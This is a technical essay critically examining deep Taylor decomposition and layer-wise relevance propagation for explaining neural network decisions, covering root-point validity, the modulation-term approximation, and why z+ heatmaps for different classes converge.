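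In the case with $N/P = 0.9$, suppose that all 100 excitatory neurons have the same positive weights from below and no biases, while the inhibitory neurons receive entirely different inputs. As the search lowers $a_j$ towards zero, it lowers the other 99 excitatory activations at the same rate. Neuron $k$ switches off a tenth of the way along the path, and the true relevance of $j$ is zero from there on. The relevance model still gives 90% of the original relevance at that point and reaches zero only at the end of the path.

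If the inhibitory neurons instead receive the same inputs in the same proportions, $N$ falls at the same rate as $P$, so $N/P$ stays at 0.9 and $c_j$ is constant all the way to the root. If inhibition falls half as fast as excitation, neuron $k$ switches off about 18% of the way along the path.

The shares can be right even when the root is misplaced. When neuron $k$ switches off after a tenth of the way, the true relevance function falls ten times as steeply as the model, over a tenth of the distance. The inputs still receive the same relevance as they would under the true function, because the model's slopes are all wrong by the same factor. The shares go wrong when only some of the inputs to $j$ also drive the inhibition, as in the example with output $x_1$, where $x_2$ excited the inhibitory neuron and $x_1$ did not.

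I think the main weakness of the dilution argument is that it leaves out these joint movements. Their many small effects can cancel, but the argument doesn't show that they do.

In a network without biases, scaling all the activations of a layer by the same factor leaves $c_j$ unchanged under all three rules, because the numerators and denominators in the recursion scale by that factor too. The LRP-0 search scales the activations this way, but the z+ search leaves the inputs with negative weights unchanged.

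### The pooling ratio

In the version of the model with a separate pooling layer, the pooling ratio $\rho_k$ also has to be constant. For max-pooling, it is the largest activation in the pool divided by the sum of all the activations in the pool. In a pool of four units, this ratio ranges from $1/4$, when all four are equally active, to 1, when only one is active. For $L^2$-norm pooling over four units, it ranges from $1/2$ to 1.

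Suppose a pool has activations 4, 0, 0 and 0, and hold the top-down term fixed at 1. The true relevance of the pooling neuron is 4. If the other three units also rise to 4, the maximum and the true relevance remain at 4, but the model keeps the ratio of the maximum to the sum at 1 and predicts 16. If all four units start at 4 and three are switched off, the model keeps the ratio at 1/4 and underestimates the relevance, predicting 1 instead of 4.

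The ratio also responds to small changes in the activations. With activations 4, 2, 1 and 1, the ratio is $1/2$, and its relative sensitivity to the largest activation is 0.5. A 10% increase in that activation therefore raises the ratio by almost 5%, far more than the 0.9% we found for a wide layer. The ratio and the top-down term are multiplied, so to first order their relative changes add.

The ratio can vary more in a larger pool, falling as low as $1/n$ for $n$ units. Montavon and colleagues' argument about large pools is weaker when a root search removes one kind of feature from the image and leaves others, because this can change how many units in the pool are active.

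*Hidden Monotonicity* uses the winner-take-all rule for max-pooling, which involves no ratio. Under this rule, the strongest unit has the same modulation term as the pooling neuron. As with LRP-0, the pooling step is exact within a linear region and discontinuous at its boundary.

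## Whether the root points are valid for the true relevance function

A relevance model matches the true relevance function at the data point, but a Taylor expansion also needs a root point. Sixt and Landgraf ask whether the true function behaves the same way at the root, because they accept a locally constant modulation term only if the root lies in the data point's linear region.

### Where the root lies

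For a neuron $k$ and a search direction $v$, the training-free model puts the root at

$$\tilde{a}_j = a_j - \frac{v_j}{\sum_{j'} v_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, a_k$$

The modulation term $c_k$ has cancelled, so the root's position depends only on neuron $k$'s own weights, bias and inputs. Between the data point and the root, other neurons in the same layer or in higher layers may switch on or off. Sixt and Landgraf observe that nothing in the method prevents this, and expect the root to end up outside the region.

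Their first proposition concerns how far away a root can be. Let $f$ stand for the part of the network from the current layer up to the explained output, and let $N_g(a)$ be the linear region of a function $g$ around the activations $a$. The proposition is that

$$N_R(a) \subseteq N_f(a)$$

where $R$ is the relevance function of the exact recursion. The proof works down from the output. At the top, the relevance is the output itself, so the two regions are the same. Each step down puts another layer inside the relevance function, which adds boundaries and removes none.

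If this is right, the recursion fails at one of the things Montavon and colleagues wanted it to do, which was to avoid roots so close to the image that the difference explains nothing. If valid roots have to stay inside the network's own linear regions, splitting the expansion into layers doesn't let them be any farther from the image.

The proposition is less damaging than it looks, because it holds for all the neurons of a layer together. Their relevances add up to the output, so if none of their slopes change, neither does the output's slope. But the recursion expands each neuron's relevance separately, and each expansion only has to be exact for its own neuron.

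The earlier example $f(x) = \max(0, x) + 2\max(0, x - 1)$ shows the difference. At $x = 2$, the network's linear region is $x > 1$. The first hidden neuron's relevance is $\max(0, x)$, which is linear for all $x > 0$, so expanding it at its root 0 is exact even though 0 lies outside the network's region. Sixt and Landgraf accept this in their account of the one-layer network, where they call any point on the active side of a neuron valid for that neuron. The difference also arises without biases. In $f = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, the first neuron's relevance is linear for all positive $x_1$, while the network's slopes change where $x_1 = x_2$.

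Root points have less extra room further from the output, because a neuron's relevance there depends on $c_j$ as well as $a_j$, and $c_j$ depends on much of the network above. In a densely connected network, crossing most boundaries would change $c_j$.

### Roots that stay fixed

The second proposition covers root points that do not move when the activations change slightly. Suppose the output neuron $l$ is active and its root is fixed. The first step down gives $R_k = w_{kl}(a_k - \tilde{a}_k)$, whose slope with respect to $a_k$ is just $w_{kl}$. The next step multiplies this by $w_{jk}$, and so on down to the input. The product of the weights along all the active paths is the gradient of the network, so the first-order terms are

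$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

With the reference point $\tilde{x} = 0$, this is gradient times input. The result generalises what several earlier papers had shown for LRP-0.

Sixt and Landgraf argue that fixed roots would be sensible, since we would need to search for only one root in each linear region. The root may also jump at the boundary between two regions, because the theory does not require continuity. They conclude that deep Taylor decomposition can turn into the noisy gradient it was supposed to improve on.

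The formula assumes a single reference point for the whole input, whereas the recursion allows one for each upper neuron. With separate fixed roots, the same derivation gives

$$R_i = \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\big(x_i - \tilde{x}_i^{(j)}\big)$$

where the sum runs over the active neurons. Inside one linear region this is $x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i$ minus a constant. In the example with $x = 2$, the roots are fixed at 0 and 1, so the relevance is $3x - 2 = 4$, while gradient times input gives 6.

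The constant can affect stability. As $x$ rises past 1 in this example, gradient times input jumps from 1 to 3, but the relevance with separate roots passes through 1 without a jump. This is only a mild success, because with one input conservation already forces the relevance to equal the output. With many inputs, the constants are not guaranteed to cancel the jumps. Fixed roots therefore don't always give gradient times input, but within a region the explanation still has all the dependence on the gradient that Montavon and colleagues hoped to reduce.

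### Roots that move

Most of the rules that people use have roots that move with the data. The third proposition describes what happens then. With one active output neuron $l$ above layer $k$, the relevance that passes from $k$ to $j$ is

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = w_{kl}\Big(w_{jk} - \sum_{k'} \frac{\partial \tilde{a}_k}{\partial a_{k'}}\, w_{jk'}\Big)\big(a_j - \tilde{a}^{(k)}_j\big)$$

where the inner sum runs over the active neurons in the layer of $k$. The derivatives $\partial \tilde{a}_k / \partial a_{k'}$ form the Jacobian of the root point, a table of how each coordinate of the root responds to each activation. If the root is fixed, they are all zero and we are back at the gradient.

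The theory places few restrictions on how a root point changes with the input, although it does restrict where the point may be. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that any explanation can be justified by choosing a suitable Jacobian for the root point, and that the theory is therefore insufficient.

They do not work through a case, but we can build one from the two-neuron example, where $a_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $a_2 = x_2$ and the output is $a_1 - a_2 = x_1$. At $x = (1, 1)$, the z+ rule puts the root at $\tilde{a} = (a_2, a_2) = (1, 1)$, and the exact recursion gives the whole score to the first input.

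Now let the root be $(a_1 - a_2,\ a_1 - a_2)$. At this data point it is also $(1, 1)$, and the output is zero there, so it is just as good a root. But the first neuron's relevance function is now $a_1 - (a_1 - a_2) = a_2 = x_2$. Expanding it gives the whole score to the second input, which has no effect on the output, even though both hidden neurons have the same relevance values as before and every expansion is exact.

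| How the root moves | Root at the data point | Hidden relevances | Input relevances |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tilde{a} = (a_2,\ a_2)$, the exact z+ recursion | (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| $\tilde{a} = (a_1 - a_2,\ a_1 - a_2)$ | (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| $\tilde{a} = (a_1/2,\ a_2)$, implied by the training-free model | (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The second row breaks positivity at other inputs, because the second neuron's relevance, $x_1 - x_2$, is negative when $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$. A small change fixes this near the data point. If both coordinates of the root are $a_1 - a_2 + 0.5$, each hidden neuron has a relevance of 0.5, and both relevances stay positive under small changes to the inputs. We can still reach a root of each by moving $x_2$ alone, down to 0.5 for the first neuron and up to 1.5 for the second, so $x_2$ again receives the whole score.

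Nobody would choose such a root in practice, but the example shows that the Taylor expansion can't be the reason for preferring one heatmap over another. That preference has to come from the rule for choosing roots, which needs its own justification. Montavon and colleagues were open about the freedom to choose a root, and in 2015 they already called the root point the free variable of a Taylor decomposition.

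### What the training-free model drops

The last row of the table shows that the training-free model doesn't simply ignore the Jacobian. If $k$ is the only neuron above $j$, the first-order term is $R_j = w_{jk} c_k (a_j - \tilde{a}_j)$, and dividing by $a_j$ gives

$$c_j = w_{jk}\, c_k \Big(1 - \frac{\tilde{a}_j}{a_j}\Big)$$

With $c_k$ fixed, a constant $c_j$ means that each coordinate of the root is a fixed fraction of the corresponding activation. This replaces the true Jacobian with a diagonal one whose entries are $\tilde{a}_j / a_j$.

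The model drops all the off-diagonal entries, which describe how one neuron's root coordinate responds to the other activations in the layer. In the example, the true first coordinate depends on $a_2$ but not on $a_1$, and the model reverses this. For LRP-0 without biases, the root is at zero, which is a fixed fraction of any activation, so the model drops nothing.

The training-free model also evaluates the relevance of the upper layers only at the actual activations. The exact recursion would move the lower activations to the root, rerun the upper layers from there, and take the slope of the relevance at that point.

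### Smooth activations and curved relevance functions

We might try to avoid the problems caused by the ReLU's kinks by using a smooth activation such as softplus, $\log(1 + e^z)$, which has no linear regions. A root could then lie anywhere, provided we included enough terms of the Taylor series.

The fourth proposition explains why this doesn't help much. A neuron's relevance is a slope times a distance, so differentiating it for the next step gives two terms by the product rule, one with the derivative of the distance and one with the derivative of the slope. The derivative of the slope is a second derivative of the function above. Each further step differentiates again, so a network with $n$ layers accumulates derivatives up to order $n$, and Sixt and Landgraf note that nobody knows how these chains behave. The extra derivatives would disappear if the roots were fixed, because the slope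 at the root would not change, but the roots move under the usual rules.

For ReLU networks, the proof sets the change-of-slope term to zero. This is correct for the first step below the output, where the function above is piecewise linear, but not generally further down, because a moving root can make the relevance function curved.

Take three activations that feed an output neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1 and no bias. Under the z+ rule, the relevance of the first neuron is

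$$R_1 = a_1\, \frac{a_1 + a_2 - a_3}{a_1 + a_2}$$

With $a_1 = 2$ and $a_3 = 1$, raising $a_2$ from 1 to 2 increases $R_1$ from 1.33 to 1.5, but raising it from 2 to 3 increases $R_1$ only to 1.6. No neuron switches on or off. The formula in the third proposition is therefore incomplete for z+ roots in deeper layers.

The omission strengthens the objection to the exact recursion. The true relevance function under the z+ rule need not be linear anywhere near the data point, so the first-order expansion can be inexact even when the root lies in the network's linear region, leaving some relevance in the residual.

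### The root-point experiment

Sixt and Landgraf also measured where the training-free roots fall. Their network had 10 inputs and three layers of 10 ReLU neurons each. The weights were random, and the biases were zero or negative, as Montavon and colleagues had recommended. They did not train the network, since a single network with bad roots would be enough to disprove the claim they were testing.

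They drew 1000 random inputs for which the output was above 0.1. For each one, they computed the root points explicitly and compared the network's gradient at the roots with its gradient at the input. They tested LRP-0, the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, the w-squared rule and the z+ rule.

Any root in the same linear region as the input has the same gradient as the input. None of the four rules produced roots that all met this condition. For the gamma rule, 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input. Two points with equal gradients can still lie in different regions, since every path between them may cross a region with another gradient, so at most 38.70% of the gamma rule's roots were in the input's region.

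In a second measurement, the output stayed exactly the same for 13.85% of the gamma rule's roots, although one would expect it to change when we move to a root. Sixt and Landgraf remark that such roots, at least, do not explain the output.

The experiment shows that the method doesn't keep its roots inside the network's linear regions. It is harder to say how many of the expansions are invalid.

The gradient test compares gradients of the whole network, although each root is a root of one neuron's relevance. In the one-layer example at $x = 2$, the root at 0 would fail the test because the network's slope is 1 just above 0 and 3 at the data point, even though the expansion at that root is exact. A fairer test would compare the slopes of each neuron's own relevance function.

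The pseudocode also places the roots differently from the formula at the start of this section, because it computes the distance to the root from the relevance $R_k$ instead of the activation $a_k$. The two agree only if $c_k = 1$, as it is for the output neuron. For example, the neuron with weights 2 and −1, bias −1, and inputs 3 and 1 has an activation of 4 and its z+ root at $(1, 1)$. If its relevance is 2, the pseudocode places the root at $(2, 1)$, where the neuron is still active. If its relevance is 8, the pseudocode places the root at $(-1, 1)$, which no ReLU layer can produce.

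Sixt and Landgraf checked their implementation against Captum, a software library of attribution methods, and found differences below $10^{-8}$. This is good evidence that they computed the right relevances, but little evidence about the roots. The pseudocode omits the factor $c_k$ from the slope and includes it in the distance, so their product is right even when the point is not a root. If the code follows the pseudocode, some of the points in the test were too close to the input and others too far, and the net effect on the percentages is unclear.

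A smaller problem is that Sixt and Landgraf do not say whether they left out neurons without relevance. For these neurons the computed distance is zero, so the "root" is the input itself, which has the same gradient and the same output. If they kept these neurons, part of both percentages comes from them.

They expect this to be worse in larger networks, which can have exponentially more regions. That is plausible, but they did not measure it, and training might change how the regions are arranged.

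### A root of the model

A defender of the method can accept the whole experiment and still deny that the Taylor expansion failed, because the training-free derivation expands the relevance model instead of the true relevance function. The relevance model is a single ReLU neuron, and the root lies on that neuron's boundary whatever the rest of the network does. Montavon and colleagues wrote in their tutorial that the relevance neuron is piecewise linear, so its expansion at the root contains only first-order terms.

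On this view, a root outside the network's linear region reveals a difference between the relevance model and the true relevance function it replaces, but the expansion of the model itself has no error. This seems correct, and it means that Sixt and Landgraf's verdict that the method violates its own assumptions fits the exact recursion better than the version people use. They analysed the exact recursion because it is the most general statement of the theory.

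The defence has a cost, however. If the Taylor expansion applies only to the model, its exactness tells us nothing about the network, and it doesn't even restrict how a neuron's relevance is divided. Suppose we want neuron $k$ to pass a fraction $q_j$ of its relevance to each active neuron $j$, where the fractions add up to one. We can define the model

$$\hat{R}_k(a') = \sum_j q_j R_k\, \frac{a'_j}{a_j}$$

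where $a$ stands for the actual activations and $a'$ for any others. This function equals $R_k$ at the data point and zero at the origin, and it is linear. Its Taylor terms are exactly the shares $q_j R_k$ that we asked for.

For the neuron with inputs 3 and 1 and a relevance of 4, the model $a'_1/3 + 3a'_2$ gives a relevance of 1 to the first input and 3 to the second, although the second input inhibits the neuron. This model's expansion is as exact as the one behind the z+ rule, both shares are positive, and they sum to the neuron's relevance.

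The training-free model is better than this one because it uses the neuron's actual weights and is zero whenever the neuron is inactive. If $c_k$ were constant, the training-free model would also have the right slopes. These reasons to trust the model come from the network and from the argument about the modulation term. Taylor's theorem is used only in the last step, which would work equally well for a bad model.

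The location of the root does not show how good the model is, either. In the last row of the table, the training-free model decomposes $0.5(x_1 + x_2)$ at $x = (1, 1)$, and the z+ search moves straight towards the origin. All the points on the way are in the network's linear region, and the true relevance, $x_1$, is also zero at the origin. The root would pass the gradient test and is valid for both functions. Yet the model assigns 0.5 to each input, while the true function assigns all the relevance to the first input, because the two functions have different slopes.

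A direct test would compare the slopes of the true relevance function with those of the model at the data point, then recompute the true relevance along the path to the root to see where it vanishes. Sixt and Landgraf provide pseudocode for the exact recursion, which recomputes the upper relevances at each root and could be adapted for this test in small networks. They do not report a comparison of the recursion's explanations with those of the training-free model.

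### How the literature describes the foundation

Before the criticism appeared, papers on LRP often presented the Taylor argument as settled. Kohlbrenner and colleagues write in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) that LRP "finds its mathematical foundation" in deep Taylor decomposition. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview by Holzinger and colleagues that cites this theoretical basis as a reason to consider LRP trustworthy and robust.

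The method's inventors were sometimes more careful, as in their 2020 review, which described relevance models as tractable local approximations. That description is close to the defence above. A limited search found no direct reply from them to Sixt and Landgraf.

*Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) accepts the finding that the roots can lie beyond the range of local linearity and treats it as a reason to select them better. It still credits deep Taylor decomposition with a theoretical advantage because of the Taylor expansion. Better roots could reduce one source of error in the exact recursion. In the training-free version, they would change the shares, but the slopes would still come from a model with a constant modulation term.

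In his dissertation, Sixt (2024) repeated the original conclusion that deep Taylor decomposition is either under-constrained or reduces to gradient times input. He and Landgraf had seen no way to repair the theory and had recommended methods with simpler justifications, such as testing which information we can delete from an image without changing the output.

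## What the approximation does over many layers

A deep network needs a sequence of relevance models, whose effects combine. Under the z+ rule, each step multiplies the relevances by a matrix of non-negative numbers. Repeated multiplication by such matrices tends to erase the differences between the starting vectors, so the heatmaps for two different classes can end up almost identical.

### A z+ step as a matrix

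If we write the relevances of a layer as a column of numbers, the z+ rule becomes

$$R_j = \sum_k Z_{jk} R_k, \qquad Z_{jk} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}$$

Column $k$ of $Z$ contains the shares that neuron $k$ passes down. They are non-negative and add up to one. The matrix depends on the weights and activations, but not on the class being explained. The class determines only the relevances at the top.

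Take a network with three neurons in every layer and no biases. Each neuron adds two activations from the layer below and subtracts the third:

$$a_1 + a_2 - a_3, \qquad a_2 + a_3 - a_1, \qquad a_3 + a_1 - a_2$$

If all three inputs are 1, every activation in the network is 1. Each neuron then passes half of its relevance to each of its two excitatory inputs, so every layer has the same matrix:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 3/8 & 3/8 \\ 3/8 & 1/4 & 3/8 \\ 3/8 & 3/8 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

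The columns of $Z^3$ are the heatmaps of the three outputs after three layers, and they are already similar. We can compare them with gradient times input, which is exact here because the network has no biases:

| Layers | z+, output 1 | z+, output 2 | Gradient times input, output 1 | Gradient times input, output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | −1, 3, −1 | −1, −1, 3 |
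| 3 | 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.25, 0.375 | −5, 3, 3 | 3, −5, 3 |

Each layer halves the distance between the two z+ heatmaps and doubles the distance between the two gradient explanations. With three layers, raising the first input lowers output 1 and raises output 2, yet the z+ heatmaps give this input positive relevance for both outputs. After ten layers, the distance between the z+ heatmaps is about a thousandth of what it was at the top, and both are nearly uniform. The shared pattern is uniform only because the example is symmetric. In a real network, it depends on the image and the lower layers.

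### Why the products approach rank one

A matrix has rank one if all its columns are multiples of a single column. Multiplying it by any vector gives that column again, up to a factor. For z+ matrices the columns of the product also add up to one, so in the limit they are all equal to some fixed column $\bar{c}$, and the explanation becomes

$$R = \bar{c} \sum_k R_k$$

The upper layers now affect only the total. Software usually normalizes a heatmap before displaying it, which removes the total as well.

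Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices themselves approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. In their geometric explanation, the columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by the next matrix produces non-negative combinations of those columns, which stay inside the cone. Each further matrix shrinks the cone, which converges to a single direction.

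Two non-negative columns are orthogonal when their upper neurons draw on entirely different lower neurons. If this separation continues through all the layers, the relevance of the two neurons never mixes. Dense layers, in which every neuron connects to every neuron below, satisfy the conditions. A 1-by-1 convolution treats each image position separately, so convergence happens only within a position. Larger kernels overlap, so convergence also spreads across positions, though more slowly than in a dense layer.

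A real network has a finite number of layers, so we can't tell from the theorem alone how similar its heatmaps will be. Sixt and colleagues found that convergence was exponentially fast in simulations, as it is in our example, and they also measured it in trained networks.

### Measurements on trained networks

The measurements used 200 validation images for each of three networks: a small one with four convolutional and two dense layers, trained on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. One test compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen class, using SSIM, a measure of image similarity that is 1 for identical images. SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge, including the z+ rule, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one VGG-16 example, Sixt and colleagues used the z+ rule to explain "Persian cat" and "King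 Charles Spaniel" for the same image. After they scaled both heatmaps to the range from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of the difference was 0.000371.

The randomization test from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), which PatternAttribution failed, gave a similar result. With the converging methods, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after randomization reached the convolutional layers of VGG-16. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a z+ heatmap, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the original with the inverted heatmap and used the higher similarity.

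They then kept the parameters fixed and assigned random relevances to an upper layer. For each image, they propagated five random vectors downward and measured the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. All the tested methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99, although LRP-alpha5-beta4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. For the z+ rule on the small network, the median was within one millionth of 1. In convolutional layers, they computed the cosine separately at each image position, so a value of 1 would still allow the relative brightness of different parts of the heatmap to change.

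Sixt and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the problem because the usual image datasets show one kind of object per picture, so a heatmap that marks the object looks right for whatever class we explain. Montavon and colleagues had already noticed something similar. Their 2017 tutorial advises against using many fully connected layers because relevance can lose its connection to the predicted concept. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* now lists failing sanity checks as the common failure of backpropagation with modified rules, although its example is guided backpropagation, a related method that discards negative gradients.

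### What negative relevance changes

LRP-0 avoids the convergence because its matrices contain negative entries that can cancel positive ones. A few negative entries are not enough, since LRP-alpha2-beta1 assigns negative relevance and still converged in the measurements. With large enough parameters, the alpha-beta rule stopped converging, but the heatmaps became noisy.

DeepLIFT explains the difference between the network's output for an image and its output for a reference image. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but in a linear layer a negative weight can turn one into the other. Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. Unlike the original, the modified method converged. Negative relevance therefore seems to prevent convergence only if it can interact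 with positive relevance as it passes down through the layers.

### The dispute over CLEVR-XAI

Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about the z+ rule using CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of questions about pictures of simple geometric objects. Masks mark the objects relevant to each question, so one can check where the relevance falls. Sixt and Landgraf report that the z+ heatmaps matched the target objects particularly well, and that Arras and colleagues suggested the convergence might matter mainly in networks with very many layers.

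Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup with a relation network, which answers questions by comparing pairs of image positions. Their network was 93.47% accurate, compared with 93.3% in the original. They computed 1000 z+ heatmaps for the correct answer and compared them with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with heatmaps for a different question.

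The average differences were small in both comparisons. When only the explained answer changed, the heatmaps looked the same. Changing the question visibly moved the highlighted regions, and about ten times as many pixels changed by nearly the full range of the heatmap.

The matrices can explain both results. The relation network combines the image features at every pair of positions on an 8-by-8 grid with a numerical summary of the question, so a new question changes the activations in the layers that follow. These activations are part of $Z$, so the matrices change too, and their product converges to a different column. The answer being explained enters only through the relevances at the top, and the product erases their effect. Sixt and Landgraf add that the network learns its image and question features together, so features that match the question can produce stronger activations at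 the relevant objects.

The benchmark measures a real property of the z+ heatmap, which does follow the network's processing of the question. But a good score doesn't show that the heatmap explains the answer. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the heatmap would stay the same if someone retrained only the final layers to answer "cube" instead of "sphere".

The comparison has its own limitation. If a question asks about the shape of one object, the evidence for both "cube" and "sphere" lies on that object, so even correct explanations might highlight the same region. They should still differ somewhat within the object, because an edge that supports one answer can count against the other. The cat and dog example avoids this problem.

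### Contrastive and composite remedies

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) noticed that LRP heatmaps for different classes were too similar and proposed a contrastive variant. It computes one z+ heatmap for the class of interest and another for all the other classes together, normalizes each by its sum, subtracts the second from the first and keeps the positive part.

In the three-layer example, the normalized heatmap is (0.25, 0.375, 0.375) for output 1 and (0.375, 0.3125, 0.3125) for the other two outputs together. Subtracting the second heatmap from the first leaves 0.0625 for each of the second and third inputs and nothing positive for the first input. The contrast therefore correctly identifies the inputs that raise output 1.

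Subtraction removes the pattern the classes share, but it doesn't stop them from converging. In the example, the remaining difference halves with every layer, and normalizing the contrast for display would magnify what is left, including rounding errors. In other networks, the differences may themselves converge to a single direction, so the contrasts for different classes would differ mainly in sign and size. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the contrastive variant leaves the underlying problem unsolved. They also reject the explanation of Gu and colleagues, who attributed the problem to missing ReLU masks and pooling switches in the backward pass.

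Composite rules change the propagation itself. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) used LRP-0 in the dense layers and either the z+ rule or LRP-alpha2-beta1 in the convolutional layers, and found that the heatmaps changed with the class. This makes sense because dense layers mix relevance most thoroughly, and LRP-0 preserves the differences between classes there.

Below the dense layers, convergence starts again. Sixt and colleagues found that on VGG-16, changes in the upper layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the heatmap but not bring out different details within a region. Sixt and Landgraf note that if the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the class can rescale the heatmap only on an 8-by-8 grid. That may be enough to show which of two animals the network responded to, but not which details of the animal mattered.

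The composite worked less well on ResNet-50. This network averages each channel over all positions before its only dense layer, so the backward pass starts with the same gradient vector at every position. The last convolutional layers have only 7-by-7 positions, so a few 3-by-3 kernels can mix relevance across most of them.

### How much a randomization test can show

Binder and colleagues (2023) point out that a method that produced random noise would do very well on a randomization test, because SSIM is close to zero for two maps whose pixels are uncorrelated. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for a method, and a ranking by SSIM could place noisy methods too high.

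Randomizing a network's upper layers may not completely change even a correct explanation. The relevance of a lower neuron is $R_j = a_j c_j$, and the randomization changes $c_j$ but not $a_j$. A neuron that was inactive stays inactive and receives no relevance, so we should expect some similarity between the heatmaps from before and after randomization.

These objections don't explain the results for the z+ rule very well. The heatmaps also barely changed when a different class was explained, and that test leaves all the parameters in place. The test with random relevances doesn't depend on SSIM, and it showed the alignment that the theorem predicts.

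*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes interpreting these heatmaps as the input information that the network uses for its decision, rather than as a score for each input. This fits the CLEVR results, where the heatmaps showed the object the question was about. But under this interpretation, the heatmaps no longer divide the score of one class among the inputs, which was the original aim.

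### Singular values of conserving rules

The more recent *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025; CVPR Findings 2026) uses the same matrices to study how large relevance can become. It covers any rule whose shares add up to one and analyses the singular values of the rule's matrices, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. A rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value.

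The stated result is that $\sqrt{R/S}$ is always a singular value for a layer with $S$ inputs and $R$ outputs, but the proof shows only that the largest singular value is at least this big. The stated result holds if every input receives the same total share, as in our three-neuron example, but not in general. For example, the conserving matrix with columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6) has singular values of about 1.02 and 0.39, although $\sqrt{R/S}$ is 1.

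They also prove an upper bound for the alpha-beta rules, with $\alpha = 1 + \beta$:

$$\sigma_{\max} \le \sqrt{R}\,\sqrt{(1+\beta)^2 + \beta^2}$$

For the z+ rule, $\beta$ is zero, so the bound is $\sqrt{R}$. The gamma rule approaches the same bound as $\gamma$ grows. The bound does not depend on the size of the weights, whereas the corresponding bound for the gradient grows with them. Binder and colleagues compare this to gradient clipping, which limits how large gradients can become during training.

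Multiplying the bounds over many layers gives a very large number, but bounding the relevances directly gives a tighter limit. If the total relevance starts at 1, the relevances under the z+ rule always stay between 0 and 1. For $\beta > 0$ and $n$ layers, the range of the relevances is at most $2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}$, which still doesn't depend on the weights.

Binder and colleagues say that this independence explains why LRP reacts so little to randomization. It can explain why the heatmap's values stay in a similar range when the weights change, but not why the pattern stays the same, because the bounds limit only the largest singular value, and convergence to rank one depends on the others. The matrix $Z$ in the three-neuron example has singular values 1, 1/2 and 1/2, while the identity matrix, which passes each neuron's relevance straight down, has 1, 1 and 1. Both matrices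 conserve relevance and satisfy the bounds, but only the powers of $Z$ approach rank one.

Alongside the bounds, Binder and colleagues tested how stable heatmaps are when the image changes. They averaged heatmaps over randomly altered copies of an image and measured how far two such averages differed. In the supplement to the conference version, for ResNet-50 with altered colours, the averages for gradient times input differed more than 1,300 times as much as those for the z+ rule. Most of this gap came from the scale of the heatmaps, and normalization reduced the factor to between 5 and 6. The z+ heatmaps were therefore more stable, but these experiments did not vary the upper layers or the explained class.

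### Two causes

The convergence involves two properties of the training-free model. The z+ root makes every share positive, and the constant modulation term makes the shares the same for every class, because $c_k$ cancels. Sixt and Landgraf correctly trace the positive matrices to the choice of root but leave out the constant modulation term. We can separate the two properties in the three-neuron network with two layers.

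Suppose that we explain output 1. The z+ rule gives the first two hidden neurons a relevance of 0.5 each, and the true relevance function of the first is the curved one from the earlier example with three activations:

$$R_1 = a_1\,\frac{a_1 + a_2 - a_3}{a_1 + a_2}$$

At the data point, the relevance has slopes of 0, 1.5 and −1 with respect to the three inputs. The training-free model holds the fraction constant at 0.5, which gives slopes of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. If we apply the idea of the z+ rule to the true slopes, we lower only the second input. The relevance falls linearly and reaches zero when this input is 2/3, so the expansion is exact and the second input receives all of the 0.5. The other hidden neuron also passes all its relevance to the second input. For output 2, the same calculation assigns all the relevance to the third input.

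| Shares | Modulation term | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (z+) | held constant | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Positive | allowed to vary | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Signed (LRP-0) | constant, exactly | −1, 3, −1 | −1, −1, 3 |

With the true slopes, the heatmaps are still positive and conserve the score, but they no longer overlap. The second hidden neuron passes its relevance to the second input when we explain output 1 and to the third input when we explain output 2. The training-free model always splits that relevance equally between the two inputs. Keeping relevance positive therefore doesn't force the heatmaps for different classes to look alike. A two-layer example can't show how often correcting the slopes would help in a deep network, where the exact recursion also has problems.

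The heatmaps can also converge when the modulation term has no error. With positive weights and zero biases, the approximation is exact, but the z+ matrices can still converge to rank one. Their convergence is then correct, because the heatmaps equal gradient times input and the outputs depend on the inputs in nearly the same proportions. The convergence is misleading when negative weights keep the classes distinct in the network, as in our example.

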